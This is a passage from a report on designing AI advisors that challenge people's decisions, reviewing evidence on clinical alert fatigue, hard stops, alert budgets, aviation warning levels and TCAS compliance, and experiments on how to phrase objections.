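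That is only weak evidence against desensitization. Six reminders are a small sample, and these clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have grown used to alerts in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A designer should assume that both explanations may be partly true.

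### Why the 30% figure does not show cause

Ancker and colleagues observed ordinary practice, so the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients. The researchers adjusted for the number of recorded illnesses, but that doesn't account for every difference. For example, a patient who arrives in a crisis may set off several reminders about routine care, and the clinician may be right to postpone them all.

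The effect could also run in the other direction. If a clinician ignores a reminder, it may well appear again at the next visit, so low acceptance could increase both the number of reminders and the share of repeats. Clinicians who received more *drug* alerts per visit also accepted a larger share of their reminders, by 91% for each additional drug alert, which fits poorly with simple overload.

Much of the difference could arise because clinicians have time to act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit. If so, raising the number of reminders from 3.2, the median in this study, to 4.2 would reduce the share they accept by 24%, which is within the confidence interval. The extra reminder wouldn't make clinicians less careful, but they wouldn't act on any more reminders either. If the true fall is 30% and the extra reminder causes it, clinicians would act on about 8% fewer reminders in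 total than before.

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning clinicians to receive many or few low-value alerts, giving everyone the same important alerts, and comparing how the two groups responded to the important ones. The nearest example that Ancker and colleagues cite is a randomized trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week lowered recipients' odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. This is evidence that receiving more messages makes people remember less of them, but the trial did not test whether people made worse decisions.

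### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

Removing alerts should help if overload is the problem. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this at a Japanese university hospital. In a survey with a 25% response rate, 81% of the doctors and dentists who prescribed drugs found the number of alerts excessive, and 55% sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them.

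The hospital removed two pop-ups. One told doctors that a drug was "powerful" but didn't require them to act. The other warned that the hospital would receive a lower payment for a prescription of seven or more drugs. The researchers estimated from prescription counts that the two had produced about 13,000 alerts a month, of which 10,500 were about powerful drugs.

According to the paper's abstract, removing the alert did not significantly alter prescribing, but the results section lists two significant changes. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point when the alert was removed. The share with powerful drugs did not change immediately, but its trend turned downward by about a tenth of a percentage point per month. The first change is what one would expect if the payment warning had been discouraging a few long prescriptions. The second is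 harder to attribute to the removal, because removing a deterrent should not reduce prescribing.

Both changes could have other causes, because the pandemic disrupted the study period and there was no comparison hospital. The dates are also hard to reconcile. The paper presents the removal as a response to a February 2022 survey, but its analysis covers the twelve months before and after a change at the start of that year.

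The study suggests that a hospital can remove many low-value alerts with little effect on the behaviour those alerts were meant to influence. It can't show whether doctors then gave more attention to the remaining alerts, which was the main reason for removing any, because the hospital's record system couldn't count alerts or track responses to them. The researchers observed no patient harm from the change, but a study of one hospital over one year would probably miss a rare harm.

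Removing alerts can also lower the override rate without making clinicians more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists there had received 1,000 alerts and accepted 70, removing 500 that nobody ever accepted would have left 70 accepted out of 500, an override rate of exactly 86%. The removal would have saved the pharmacists time without changing how they responded to the remaining alerts.

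Agreeing on which alerts to remove is also difficult. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether their hospital could safely turn off 24 frequently overridden drug-interaction alerts, and found few opportunities to do so. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site, describes a hospital overhaul that cut drug-interaction alerts by 40%, partly by taking laboratory results into account. Two patient safety events occurred during the study, but without a count from before the overhaul, nobody can tell whether that was an increase.

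### Passive notices, pop-ups and required reasons

A designer who keeps an alert must decide how hard it should be to ignore. Passive notices are already by far the most common kind. At the Mayo Clinic, 93% of 51 million alert events in six months were either passive or never displayed. Clinicians in Khan and Schnipper's interviews wanted more alerts to be passive, either as flags or as batches they could deal with when they had time. None of the studies here directly compares a passive notice with a pop-up for the same error, so designers have to test whether interrupting helps.

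The review by Hussain and colleagues comes closest to comparing pop-ups with other kinds of alerts. It covers 39 articles from 2007 to 2017 and counts an alert as accepted only if the doctor changed the prescription. Among the 22 studies that searched patient records for such changes, doctors accepted an average of 39% of pop-ups and 62% of alerts that reached them in other ways. Of the seven alternatives to pop-ups, four sent the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the doctor, two used fax or mail, and one had doctors start the check themselves.

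Hussain and colleagues concluded that matching alerts to people's roles was the only alternative that appeared to increase acceptance. They suggest that pharmacists may be more polite than a pop-up and better at recognising what is relevant. But a filter can raise the acceptance rate without correcting more errors. Suppose 40 of 100 alerts call for a change, and doctors act on those 40. If a pharmacist first discards 35 of the irrelevant alerts, doctors will accept 40 of 65, and the acceptance rate will rise from 40% to 62%. Doctors benefit from having less to read, but patients receive the same prescriptions.

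Some pop-ups in the review labelled the level of risk, and others required doctors to give a reason before overriding them. Neither feature appeared to increase acceptance. When van der Sijs added seriousness levels to alert texts, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That could be an improvement if they were dismissing minor alerts with good reason. Tiers, such as the traffic-light colours in AI Consult, should therefore help people decide which alerts need the most attention, but designers shouldn't expect them to increase acceptance of all alerts.

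Van der Sijs and colleagues argue that requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert prompts them to reconsider and shows the hospital which rules need fixing. However, doctors may choose whichever answer closes the window fastest. In the study by Slight and colleagues, when doctors gave as their reason that they would monitor the patient, the records contained evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases. Requiring a reason is worth the effort only if someone reads the answers and checks a sample against what happened next.

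### Hard stops

Hussain and colleagues excluded hard stops because these restrict what doctors can do, so compliance is weak evidence that they agree. The best evidence on hard stops is a randomized trial published in 2010 and described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011). It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic combination that increases warfarin's risk of bleeding. The trial included 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals.

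If clinicians in one group ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, the computer blocked the order. They could get it through by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. This second option made the block a "nearly hard" stop. In the comparison group, a pharmacist phoned to warn about the combination, which was the hospital's usual practice. The trial therefore compared a block with a phone call, so it can't show how much better a block is than a pop-up.

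The block cut reordering by about half. Clinicians who received it reordered the drug within ten minutes after 43% of 194 alerts, compared with 86.5% of the 148 occasions when the other group would have received one. Strom and Schinnar describe the first group as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds, not in the share of orders re-entered. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, so even a very forceful alert may become less effective over time.

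It also delayed or prevented needed treatment. Two patients went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Another waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it for prevention. The alert had appeared for orders involving only 52 patients, so four such cases is a high rate. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by the delays, but the hospital's ethics board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial early. The board had earlier questioned whether it was ethical to deny the comparison group the alert.

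Strom and Schinnar could not say whether the block did more good than harm, because nobody had measured how many bleeding episodes it prevented. The trial shows that a hard stop needs a quick override for urgent cases. Patients who needed both drugs were uncommon but predictable, and the alert mentioned urgent need as an exception. But getting the exception required a phone call, and some clinicians may have been too busy to make it or may have taken the refusal as final.

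### When people respond but patients do not benefit

Getting clinicians to accept more alerts is useful only if the resulting changes help patients. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up warning of a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors often miss. The researchers randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to have the alert or not. It appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the patient's record, until that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. Either response silenced it for 48 hours. The alert offered a set of tests but did not recommend a treatment.

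Doctors responded to the alert by recording the condition more often, for 70% of patients with the alert and 63% of those without it, and by ordering more fluids and urine tests. But 21.3% of patients with the alert died, needed dialysis or got worse within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those without it.

The results differed between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group. At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with the alert, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, and the non-teaching group had just 765 patients. None of the measured changes in care appeared to explain the deaths. The finding is too uncertain to prove that the alert caused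 any deaths, but it is a good reason to monitor each site separately.

Later studies have not found that these alerts save lives. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies, including this one, and found no significant difference in deaths, although patients whose doctors received alerts had more dialysis and a somewhat lower risk of getting worse. The benefit was larger when the alert came with instructions for care. However, in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested alerts with such instructions in a randomized trial of 2,208 patients and found that they changed care without improving outcomes.

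Drug alerts have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviews 69 studies, almost all of which report improved prescribing. This may be because a doctor warned about a wrong dose knows what to do, while acute kidney injury has many causes and few proven treatments. An advisor should therefore interrupt only when the person can take a specific action that is likely to help.

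Combining these results with the conditions for blocking an action gives a rough guide to force.

| Form | When to use it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | The error is minor, or someone can correct it later | Nobody opens it |
| Pop-up | The harm is serious and the person can act on it now | People close it out of habit |
| Required reason | Exceptions are common and the designer will use the reasons | People pick the quickest answer |
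| Hard stop | The action is almost never right and a delay is safe | The rare patient who needs the action has to wait |

### Setting an alert budget

An alert budget is a limit on how many interruptions a person receives. At the limit, a designer who wants to add an alert must remove or soften another. Without a budget, alerts tend to accumulate. In Khan and Schnipper's interviews, the staff who approve alerts described pressure to add one after a safety incident or a new regulation, and a general view that too many alerts are better than too few.

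No study has established the right number of alerts. Khan and Schnipper cite an estimate that hospital staff at one American health system received 53,106 interruptive alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them in total, or less than five seconds on each. The alerts directly took up little time, so a limit based on time would permit far too many. It is better to start from the present number, reduce it in stages, and watch whether people correct more or fewer serious errors.

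**Alerts should be counted per person and per case.** An average across the organisation can hide a few people who receive most of the alerts. Counting by case shows when a single case generates many alerts. In the trial by Wilson and colleagues, the system generated about 38 alerts per patient, including the silent ones it recorded for the comparison group, because many clinicians opened the same record. Running alerts silently, known as shadow mode, provides these counts before anyone sees an alert. The Boston hospital usually does this for a few weeks with new alerts.

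A limit on the number of alerts risks giving a lethal overdose the same weight as a missing form. A clinician with very sick patients may also reach the limit early and then miss the warning that matters most. The few most dangerous errors should therefore be exempt from the limit, and the designer should set separate limits for different kinds of work.

An advisor can stay silent after an override as long as the person, patient and problem are the same. In Ancker and colleagues' study, clinicians overrode 99.9% of repeated drug alerts that they had overridden before, so showing these again achieved almost nothing. Repeats are harder to detect with a language model, which may word the same objection differently each time, so the designer has to match objections by subject.

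The first override may have been a mistake, though, and the patient's condition may have changed since. A drug combination that was acceptable last month may be dangerous once the patient's kidneys begin to fail. The alert should return when the dose, a relevant test result or the responsible clinician changes, and after a fixed period even if nothing changes. Until then, a small mark beside the order can show that an objection is still open, so people don't mistake the lack of an alert for approval.

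**Each alert should go to the person who can act on it.** The most frequently overridden alert at the Mayo Clinic, which staff overrode 99% of the time, prompted them to verify the drugs a patient had taken before admission. It appeared to doctors who opened that part of the record before pharmacists had finished their share of the work. One clinician in Boston asked why doctors had to order antiseptic wipes for patients when a nurse could do it.

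Redirecting an alert can move the overload to someone else. It can also delay a correction until after the patient has taken the drug, and doctors may check less carefully if they believe a pharmacist will catch their errors. Van der Sijs and colleagues list trust in a pharmacy check, including one that doesn't exist, among the conditions that lead to mistakes. Designers should also count the new recipient's alerts and name someone to receive them when that person is away.

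Basic warnings can still help specialists who already know the dangers, because expertise offers little protection against mistakes made when busy or interrupted. Van der Sijs and colleagues cite a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors occurred when people who were busy or interrupted carried out a good plan poorly.

**Frequent overrides can be a sign of a faulty alert.** Al Wahsh and colleagues ranked alerts by how often staff overrode them and looked for any whose daily frequency had at least doubled or halved. They sorted the results by hospital, department and type of user, and asked a panel of more than thirty experts why staff were overriding the worst ones. Of the eight most overridden alerts with a stable trend, three had design faults and four others existed to satisfy regulations. One of the faulty alerts, about suicidal thoughts, relied on old diagnoses in the patient's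 record instead of the reason for admission.

Software logs alone would not have revealed some of the causes. An alert about patients in the wrong kind of isolation became much more frequent in April 2023, mostly at one site. The technical staff found no error in its logic, but interviews linked the rise to the end of universal masking, after which the alert no longer fitted the way people worked. An advisor based on a language model needs similar monitoring, but it has no fixed list of alerts, so the designer must first sort its objections into types.

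A search that starts with overrides will miss alerts that have stopped working, because an alert that never appears can't be overridden. In the log, a broken overdose warning looks the same as a month without overdoses. Regularly entering invented prescriptions that should trigger each important alert will catch these failures.

**Every alert should have an owner and an expiry date.** The Mayo Clinic asked for a report within three months of introducing an alert. In Boston, a member of the information systems team admitted that the hospital had "slacked a bit" in reviewing alerts after launch. Reviews are harder to skip if alerts turn off automatically when their owners don't renew them. To renew an alert, the owner should have to show that people act on it and that their actions help. People acted on the kidney alerts, but this wasn't shown to help.

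Expiry is dangerous for alerts about rare disasters, because a warning that has prevented one death in five years may have prevented none in the last six months. The owner of such an alert should show that it still works on test cases and that the danger still exists. When an ordinary alert expires, the designer can return it to shadow mode instead of deleting it, and reactivate it if the errors it would have flagged become more common.

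## Which warnings to rank, delay or suppress: evidence from aviation

Designers who set an alert budget still have to decide which alert should come first when two appear together, and whether to hold one back while someone is busy with something more urgent. Aviation has explicit rules for both decisions. It also has good records of how pilots and air traffic controllers respond, because radar and flight recorders show what each aircraft did in the seconds after an alert.

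### How cockpits ration attention

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the requirements for alerts on airliners in *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, in force since 2011. The rule sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know about a problem and how soon they must act on it.

| Level | When the crew must know | When the crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
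| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Not urgently | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. An advisory can be a line of text somewhere the crew checks from time to time. The rule also limits other uses of red and amber in the cockpit, which helps those colours keep their meaning.

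These levels grade alerts by urgency, not probability. Alerts from AI advisors should be graded the same way, though designers may be tempted to use probability because models produce it. A 30% chance that a nurse is about to give a fatal dose deserves a warning, while a 95% chance that a doctor has chosen a needlessly expensive brand deserves only an advisory.

The FAA's guidance on the rule, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), adds a fourth group at the top for dangers such as flying towards the ground. These time-critical warnings have their own sound or spoken message, such as "pull up", so the crew don't have to look at another display to find out what is wrong. The ranking can change during a flight. For example, spoken terrain warnings take priority over other warnings when the aircraft is near threatening terrain. Some faults need no alert, such as the failure of one sensor when several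 others measure the same thing.

The rule requires designers to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts, and whether an alert is inappropriate or unnecessary can depend on its timing. Airliners commonly hold back less urgent alerts during the fast part of the take-off run, because braking hard at that speed can be more dangerous than taking off with a minor fault. If the fault is still there once the aircraft has climbed away, the alert appears then.

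Flight crews can acknowledge most warnings and silence their sounds. The aviation rule also requires a way to turn off the attention-getting part of an alert that is faulty and keeps distracting them. This control must be hard to use by accident or by "habitual reflexive action", and a clear sign must show that the alert is off. The usual pop-up on a hospital computer has neither protection, since one click closes it and leaves nothing on the screen.

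### Whether false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

The FAA warns in its guidance that frequent false alerts reduce a crew's confidence in the alerts and may lead them to ignore a real one, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. A high rate of dismissals is not enough to show this effect, or alert fatigue in hospitals, without evidence that people respond less often or more slowly to true alerts.

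Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, applied this test to controllers who handle aircraft between airports. Their software raises a conflict alert when two aircraft may come too close. The researchers examined the flight paths around 495 alerts and found that 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response, but there was no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers 497 alerts at five facilities and adds that a higher rate of false alerts was not associated with more cases of aircraft getting too close.

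The comparison covers only five facilities, and their controllers may differ in other ways. Even at the lowest rate, more than one alert in four was false, so the results can't show how controllers would treat an alert that was almost always right.

Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, saw the same pattern in 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. When controllers took action, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. They classed 81% to 87% of alerts as nuisances, far above the 45% that Wickens and colleagues counted as false. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, because a correct alert can still be a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with the problem.

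Allendoerfer and colleagues thought so many nuisance alerts might desensitize controllers, and recommended better algorithms, several levels of urgency and better ways to suppress alerts. But Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the algorithms. They tested desensitization more directly, by comparing responses to true alerts at different rates of false ones.

Concern about terrain warnings in Britain rested on similar reasoning. Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* describes a UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) study of warnings that an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground. The CAA reported about seven false or nuisance warnings for every genuine one, and feared that pilots would become slower to pull up. But its flight-recorder data for the year to March 2006 contained 54 urgent warnings, of which 12 were genuine. The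 other 42 amount to 3.5 for each genuine warning, about half the reported ratio.

The higher figure may come from the study's other source, the reports that operators must file after certain incidents. The CAA suspected that these reports omitted some warnings and misdescribed others, so the recorder data are more reliable. By either count, more than three quarters of the warnings were not genuine.

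Even so, crews responded to all 12 genuine warnings well within the expected time. With only 12 cases, the true share of slow responses could still be as high as about 22%. False warnings were common in the study, but it contains no case in which they delayed a response. Flight International also cites earlier research in which pilots did often delay. One reason given there is that a terrain warning is so unexpected that it causes surprise and stress, in which case the delay would come from the rarity of warnings rather than from too many false alarms.

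*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) provides more direct support for the cry wolf effect. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a rough stand-in for flying, while they watched for collisions on a small traffic display. An imperfect alert helped them. In the first experiment, it missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms in each set of 80 aircraft. In the second, with different students, it missed only 4 but gave 16 false alarms.

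With more false alarms, students took about a second longer to respond, but only when the joystick task was easy or when the alert had three levels instead of two. This delay was modest, since responses usually took eight to ten seconds. The students also became much better at telling conflicts from harmless passes, and their joystick errors fell by about 11%. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that waiting gave each conflict more time to become clear, though they could not fully explain the improvement.

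The experiment tested only a small rise in the share of alerts that were false, from 22% to 28%. Each of the experiments had just 12 students. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that the benefits would hold for systems in which most alerts are false.

Perhaps the students slowed down and the controllers didn't because the controllers needed the alerts less. Controllers watch the same aircraft on radar as the software does, and they often act before it alerts them. The students had to take their attention away from the joystick task to check each alert, so they had a reason to put off checking the less credible ones. If this is right, the cry wolf effect should be strongest when people depend on the alert to learn about a problem and checking takes effort. Wickens and colleagues found a hint of this among the controllers too. When a conflict was hard to picture, controllers relied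 more on the system to warn them but complied less with its alerts.

Doctors are often closer to the students' position. Dismissing a challenge takes one click, while checking it may mean searching through old test results. An advisor that shows the relevant result beside its objection makes checking easier, which may protect against the cry wolf effect even if the number of false alarms stays the same.

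Adding a third alert level did not help in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments either. The two-level alert either stayed silent or announced a conflict. The three-level version added a "maybe" for near misses and narrow conflicts, the hardest cases to judge. Earlier researchers had found benefits from such alerts, but the students here were no faster or more accurate overall, and they did worse at the joystick task in the first experiment. After a "maybe", they still had to answer the same yes-or-no question. The FAA's three cockpit levels indicate how soon the crew should act, which is more useful, so these results are not evidence against them.

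### Rare instructions that pilots still don't follow

If too many false alarms were the only reason people ignored warnings, they should almost always obey a very rare one. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) allows a test of this. When two aircraft are on course to collide, TCAS issues *resolution advisories*, which are instructions to climb, descend or level off that pilots must follow promptly.

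*What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) describes a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, collected for EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic there. In over nine million flight hours, the collision-avoidance system TCAS gave 1,373 instructions, or one every 6,567 hours. Most pilots would go years between them. Yet eight seconds after an instruction, pilots had followed it in only 38% of cases. In 34%, the aircraft was moving the opposite way, and in the rest, the pilots had responded too weakly or too strongly.

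The figure for opposite responses depends heavily on the scoring method. A 2021 update to the study added a second method that was more lenient when an instruction required a large change, such as from a climb to a descent. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study and its update, gives the results of both methods.

| | Original method, 8 seconds | Original method, 12 seconds | Second method, 8 seconds | Second method, 12 seconds |
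|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Flown the opposite way | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |

Many of the aircraft first counted as going the wrong way were probably still changing direction, so that count doesn't show that a third of pilots do the opposite of what TCAS tells them. But the two methods give nearly the same result at 12 seconds, when pilots had correctly followed only a little over half of the instructions.

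Radar has other limits. It detects an instruction up to three seconds late, so pilots judged at eight seconds may have had up to eleven to respond. But the software that smooths radar tracks can misjudge how fast an aircraft is climbing. The study also left out instructions that ended within eight seconds, some of which may have ended because the pilot responded quickly. Data from the aircraft themselves would be more accurate, but airlines seldom share them. The study could not determine how much the poor responses reduced safety.

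It also didn't examine why pilots didn't comply, but the kinds of instruction suggest a possible reason. Two thirds were instructions to level off. TCAS often issues these when one aircraft is climbing and another is descending towards assigned heights 1,000 feet apart. It detects that they are closing fast and predicts a collision, but both crews may be about to level off anyway. An instruction can therefore be very rare and still seem unnecessary to the pilot who receives it.

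EUROCONTROL's leaflet *TCAS RA Not Followed* describes a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA. Pilots reported not following 15% of instructions. The main reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. The 15% figure is much lower than the radar results, perhaps because pilots count a late or weak response as following the instruction.

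Pilots who can see the other aircraft may trust what they see over a computer's prediction, even though they may be misjudging its path or looking at a different aircraft. Similarly, an experienced doctor may reject an AI advisor's challenge because of a clear memory of a test result that belongs to another patient. Identifying the exact result in question would help the doctor notice the mismatch, whereas making fewer challenges wouldn't solve the problem.

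### The Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the part that alerts played. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, gave its full analysis to the Senate in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied almost at once that they had it in sight, and took responsibility for keeping clear of it. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet and had probably mistaken another of several distant lights for it.

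According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the conflict alert in the control tower began about 26 seconds before the collision, while the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. About six seconds later, the controller asked the army crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the army helicopter pressed a microphone button during the instruction, blocking the words "pass behind". The instructor again said they could see the aircraft, and the controller again left it to them to keep clear.

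The tower had conditions that could produce alarm fatigue. It had received five conflict alerts in the last 18 minutes, and controllers said alerts often sounded for aircraft that were moving apart, or continued after they had dealt with the problem. Every alert looked and sounded the same, whether the danger was slight or extreme. Katherine Wilson (2026) of the NTSB called desensitization "a concern" in a presentation to the board.

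But the NTSB did not list alarm fatigue as a cause of the accident or a contributing factor. The causes on its investigation page include a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to act on earlier warnings, too much dependence on pilots seeing each other, and a heavy workload in the tower. In its analysis, the NTSB attributed the controller's slight delay to the other radio exchange.

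The larger problem was that the controller, after noticing the danger, asked the helicopter crew a question instead of issuing a safety alert. FAA procedures called for an alert giving the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an action such as a turn or climb. The NTSB concluded that such an alert could have enabled either crew to avert the collision. It also found that asking a question took the overloaded controller less mental effort than working out an instruction. But the question allowed the helicopter crew to repeat their mistake. In a log that recorded only whether the controller reacted, the question would have counted as a prompt response.

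The accident also shows a drawback of suppressing warnings. Nineteen seconds before the collision, the jet's TCAS gave a traffic advisory, which tells pilots to look for another aircraft. Pilots must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, but must obey a resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller (NTSB slides, 2026). A resolution advisory might have saved the jet, but TCAS does not issue them close to the ground. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), an NTSB statement, confirms that this limit prevented one here.

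Many of the airline's pilots told investigators that they didn't know the altitude at which these instructions stop. A pilot could therefore wait for an instruction the system could not give, and assume from its absence that the danger was not yet serious. The NTSB has asked the FAA to study whether a newer collision avoidance system could keep working at lower altitudes. Lowering the limit would allow more useful instructions, but pilots would also have to deal with any unnecessary ones in the last moments of a landing.

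Earlier alerts are another possible remedy. Homendy said that a system called ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before (Shepardson, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, Reuters, September 2026). The FAA had not agreed to require it. More time would have been very valuable here, but earlier alerts usually produce more false alarms because, as Wickens and Colcombe point out, predictions that look further ahead are less certain.

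The NTSB also recommended that conflict alerts in towers reflect the severity of the danger. Controllers would then not have to judge the severity themselves, which seems likely to help more than the "maybe" alert did in the student experiments. The recommendation is based on the investigators' judgment and on research about nuisance alerts, so a trial would be worthwhile before every tower adopts a particular design.

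### What carries over to AI advisors

An AI advisor can use the cockpit's levels with little change. In a clinic, a warning could flag a dangerous dose that a nurse is about to give, a caution could flag a test that the doctor must still order before the patient leaves, and an advisory could flag a vaccine that can wait until the next visit. When several objections have the same cause, the advisor should make one challenge about that cause. For example, if a patient's recorded weight is wrong and makes four doses look wrong, the advisor should question the weight once instead of questioning each dose.

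The advisor can hold a caution until the doctor finishes the current task, as long as it appears while the mistake is still easy to correct. The advisor should check the decision again before showing the caution, and drop it if the doctor has already fixed the problem. This would avoid the nuisance alerts that air traffic controllers receive after they have acted. The advisor should still record the cautions it drops, because they show that people are catching their own mistakes.

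People also need to know when the advisor is withholding challenges. If it doesn't challenge doses during emergencies, the screen should show this throughout the emergency. Otherwise, doctors may treat silence as approval when they are most hurried. The most serious warnings should prompt a specific check, such as weighing the child again, because a "confirm" button has much the same weakness as asking the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet.

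Other parts of aviation's approach are harder to copy. Its warnings concern physical facts, such as how far apart two aircraft are, and people usually find out within about a minute whether the danger was real. A doctor may not learn for months, if ever, whether an advisor's challenge to a diagnosis was warranted. This makes it hard for doctors to judge how far to trust the advisor and for researchers to count its false alarms.

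Aviation warnings also have agreed responses. Pilots have one response to "Pull up" and checklists for most other alerts. But a doctor who hears that a diagnosis may be wrong could reasonably order a test, ask a colleague, wait a day or keep the diagnosis. Agreed responses are possible for warnings about wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations, but much less so for warnings about complicated judgments.

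Pilots practise their responses as well. EUROCONTROL recommends simulator sessions with realistic, unannounced conflicts. The CAA wanted pilots to deliberately ignore a simulated "terrain" alert in clear weather, to see how close the ground is when "pull up" sounds. A hospital could let doctors practise with the advisor on invented cases, where some of its challenges are warranted and some are not. But expectations should be modest, because the TCAS results show that pilots, who have both training and an agreed response, still fell short on nearly half of the instructions.

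Finally, engineers can rank a cockpit's alerts before the aircraft flies because the list is fixed. A language model can raise objections nobody anticipated, so something has to rank each one as it arises. If the model does this itself, it may label a fatal error as an advisory. It would be safer for experts to write fixed rules for the known lethal dangers, for the model to rank everything else, and for people to regularly review a sample of the objections it placed at the lowest level.

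## How to put the objection: evidence from devil's-advocate experiments

Designers have to choose what an advisor's message will contain when it challenges a decision. Suppose a doctor prescribes the diabetes drug metformin to a patient whose last eGFR, a blood-test measure of kidney function, was 24. Guidelines rule out metformin when eGFR is below 30, because the drug can build up to dangerous levels when the kidneys filter poorly. The advisor could object in four ways.

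| Form | Example | What the doctor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare flag | "Check this prescription." | Find the problem and the remedy |
| Question | "What was this patient's last eGFR?" | Look up the result and see why it matters |
| Counter-argument | "Metformin can build up when the kidneys are failing, and this patient's last eGFR was 24." | Judge the argument and choose another treatment |
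| Different recommendation | "Prescribe linagliptin instead." | Work out what is wrong with metformin |

A doctor can follow the recommendation without learning what was wrong with metformin, or dismiss the flag without learning what it was about. The question avoids both problems only if the doctor has to look something up to answer it. "Are the kidneys all right?" would be useless, because a doctor who believes they are will say yes, as the helicopter crew near Washington did.

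When a decision has only two options, some of these differences disappear. If the choice is between admitting a patient and sending them home, telling the doctor that one is wrong amounts to recommending the other. Several of the experiments below used tasks with two options, which limits what they can show about how the forms of objection compare.

### Flags and questions compared with recommendations

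In an article for the business school INSEAD, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI pointed out critical moments without suggesting a move. In others, it showed the best move at such moments, and in the rest the players had no help.

Showing players the best move helped most at the time, but they then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. Flags helped less immediately but led to stronger play afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. A flag alone gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of being shown the best move, while weaker players got less.

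The later mistakes matter for an advisor that is usually silent, because people must make their next decisions without it. But these signals arrived before the player had chosen a move. A flag on a decision someone has already made may be less welcome, but it is more informative because it means the choice is probably wrong, not just important.

Questions did worse than direct advice in the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), an online trial with 3,793 British and American adults. One group received direct advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash, while another used the same model with instructions to encourage reflection and not give answers.

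In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Without AI, participants who had already paid a large fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than those who had paid a small one. Direct advice cut this difference to 16 points, while the reflective version did not reduce it significantly. Direct advice also did better in a scenario about judging a taxi route by one unlucky trip.

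Direct advice backfired when the model's reasoning was confused. In a choice between magazine subscriptions, the model correctly identified one option as a decoy, there to make a more expensive one look good, but then recommended the expensive one. Participants who saw this advice were more influenced by the decoy than those who had no AI.

These comparisons are less reliable than you would expect from the sample size, because dropout was uneven. Among attentive participants, 70% of the direct-advice group and 65% of the reflective group finished, compared with 94% of the group without AI. Participants also saw the advice before they answered, so it was not an objection to a decision they had already made.

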